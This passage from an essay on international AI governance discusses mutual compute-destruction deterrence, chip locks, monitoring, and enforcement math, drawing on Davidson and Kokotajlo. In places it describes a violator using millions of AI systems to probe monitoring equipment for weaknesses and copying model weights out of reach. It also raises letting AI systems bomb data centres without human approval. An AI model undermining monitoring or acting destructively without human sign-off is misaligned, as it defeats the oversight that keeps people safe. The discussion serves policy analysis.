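Plan A combines those kill switches with a threat of physical destruction. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and in its scenario the world adopts it deliberately. As Davidson describes it in Forethought, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and their chips need regular "continue" messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada, where the chips need the same messages from the United States. If either country discovers that the other has broken the deal, it stops the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

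Kokotajlo argues in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that electronic locks would cause no bloodshed, but a government might suspect that its rival had found a way round them. He considers troops stationed outside data centres cruder but harder to fool. He expects that if Chinese soldiers were about to seize an American data centre in Mongolia, the staff would destroy the chips themselves. Both sides would lose their chips, with less danger of a world war than if China fired missiles at data centres in Virginia, near Washington.

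The trigger could be a secret AI project, but Kokotajlo also mentions a country that stops letting others see into its data centres, and a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

The host countries would have to agree to this. Zvi quotes an objection from Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Zvi doesn't consider this one of the harder parts as long as Canada benefits. Kokotajlo says other countries could take Canada's place. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might welcome the money and influence. But a host could also seize or destroy the data centres on its soil, and Kokotajlo thinks it quite plausible that negotiations over who gets that power will fail.

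The reserve chips that each country keeps in cold storage, beyond its rival's reach, are meant to return both sides to roughly their old positions if the agreement collapses. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was using the stored chips, without showing the rival where to strike.

### Acting in time

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough. By the 2030s an intelligence explosion might take only days, so a delay of several days could be fatal. Even if governments discovered the violation halfway through, the violator might already have copied its new methods and its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a safe place. It would then start the next race well ahead. He expects a determined violator to begin by undermining the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. He proposes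 that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but admits this is difficult because people who strengthen the equipment also have to look for its weaknesses.

To detect violations faster, Kokotajlo proposes publishing the research data centres' activity as it happens. Monthly audits would leave a company four weeks to misbehave, and a few officials might not recognise dangerous work that the company described as harmless. Rival companies and foreign governments would have the expertise and the motive to spot it. This is a good solution if the published records are accurate, but it doesn't help much if the violator has compromised the monitoring equipment, as Davidson fears.

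The next difficulty is destroying the data centres in time. A country planning a violation could prepare to disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its sites. It might also have secretly disabled the locks on its chips. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres and from neighbouring countries. The United States would have its data centres in Mongolia and would have to keep its forces well away from there. China's data centres would be in Canada, where American forces could reach them easily.

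### Willingness to act

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would decide not to. The table gives illustrative losses for a government that finds signs of a violation, on a scale where 100 means losing everything it cares about.

| Response | Counting error | Deliberate 5% overrun | Secret intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 100 |
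| Reduce the member's quota | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Destroy its data centres and lose one's own | 30 | 30 | 40 |

If the government knew what had happened, the choice would be easy. It would wait after a counting error, reduce the quota after an overrun and attack to stop an intelligence explosion. In practice it would have to act on a probability. Choosing between waiting and attacking, and treating the alternative to an explosion as a counting error, it does better to attack if

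probability of an explosion > loss from attacking ÷ (100 − loss that remains if the attack comes too late or fails)

The last term is an average. It is 10 if attacks stop the explosion nine times in ten and 50 if they stop it half the time.

| Loss from attacking | Probability needed if attacks nearly always work | Probability needed if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 30 | 33% | 60% |
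| 60 | 67% | Attacking never pays |

The loss from attacking would rise as AI became a larger part of the economy. If the reserves in cold storage equalled the world's whole stock before the deal, then on Plan A's path an attack and the retaliation at the end of 2030 would leave 20 per cent of the world's chips. At the end of 2033, they would leave about 0.2 per cent. By then a government might need to be almost certain of a violation before it attacked, and the violator would know this.

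To stop the violator from rebuilding its data centres after an attack destroys them, the attacker would also have to destroy its fabs and robots. The violator would retaliate in kind, and both sides would lose most of their physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

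Under mutually assured destruction, fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. An American president doesn't launch missiles at Russia, because Russia would launch its own. But when a country secretly develops a more powerful AI, the same fear protects the violator. It hasn't attacked anyone's data centres, so its rival has to strike first and then suffer the retaliation. The rival also still has its whole economy to lose, whereas a nuclear power that strikes back would usually have lost its cities already.

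China would have a further reason not to attack. Under Plan A it would have about four sevenths as much computing capacity as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides fell back on their reserves. An attack would therefore worsen China's position in the race that followed and improve that of the United States. This makes the American threat more believable, but it might also tempt a president to act on weak evidence.

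Kokotajlo accepts that destroying a rival's data centres would have enormous consequences, and says it should. If the consequences were minor, governments would threaten to do it in disputes over tariffs. He wants them to be so severe that a country would carry out the threat only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining complete dominance.

Kokotajlo also describes how the threat could fail. A new American president who favours AI takes office after several years of progress on alignment, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo calls this outcome risky but still a great improvement on the present course, because everyone would have had years to study the evidence. He worries most that regulators would misjudge that evidence. The computing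 capacity built up in the meantime would make such a mistake more dangerous.

Davidson suggests that a possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval as soon as they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable but also make false alarms catastrophic. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If an automatic system had a 1 per cent chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of a mistaken attack within ten years would be almost 10 per cent.

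Locks on chips offer a safer automatic response. Chips would stop working when their permissions ran out, so a government that couldn't decide what to do would shut them down by doing nothing. If the alarm proved false, it could start sending permissions again. The violator would probably stop sending its own permissions in return, but both sides would still have their chips.

### Three powers

A third major AI power would make it harder to organise the destruction of chips. In Davidson's example, Europe catches up and puts some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country can destroy all of Europe's chips alone, so the United States has to trust China to do its part. China and Europe could also jointly start an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

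The three powers could instead let either rival shut down all of a country's chips. That would prevent two of them from protecting each other, but more governments could then cause a shutdown by mistake or out of spite. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly shutting down each rival whose chips it controls. With two powers, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 4 per cent a year. With three, each could shut down two rivals, and the chance rises to about 11 per cent.

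If a shutdown required both rivals to agree, wrongful shutdowns would be rare, but either rival could protect a violator. A compromise would be to give the consortium's inspectors a vote too, and require any two of the three to agree. The inspectors would then decide whenever the rivals disagreed, and the largest powers might refuse to give them that much control over such a serious decision.

Deciding who should respond would also be a problem. If the United States broke the agreement, China and Europe would each prefer that the other attack and suffer the retaliation, so each might wait while the violation continued.

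### A 5 per cent overrun

None of this would be a believable threat against the member that made 10.5 million H100-equivalents. Its extra production puts it about 13 days ahead of a schedule that rises fourfold a year, or 80 days ahead of one that rises 1.25-fold. At $10,000 each, the extra 500,000 H100-equivalents are worth $5 billion. If each side had 100 million in exposed data centres, destroying them all would cost $2 trillion, 400 times as much, not counting the harm to their users.

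Kokotajlo would leave lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy. He mentions tariffs, extra controls and, half seriously, not inviting the offender to the next Olympics. That may be enough for one overrun, but a member could overrun every year by too little to provoke a stronger response. If the consortium based each year's limit on the previous year's actual output, ten overruns of 5 per cent would leave the member's production 63 per cent too high.

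Locks on the chips would allow a proportionate response, because the consortium could withhold permission only from the extra chips. It could store them under seal and release them as part of the next year's quota, after deducting the penalty. The inspectors could control these permissions so that a rival couldn't turn off chips during a trade dispute.

All of this assumes that the member can show inspectors the extra chips. If it can't, the 500,000 H100-equivalents might be in a secret data centre, and the consortium would have reason to respond much more severely. A useful rule would give the member a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to present every missing chip or prove it was destroyed. After that, the consortium would treat the case as a possible secret project instead of an overrun.
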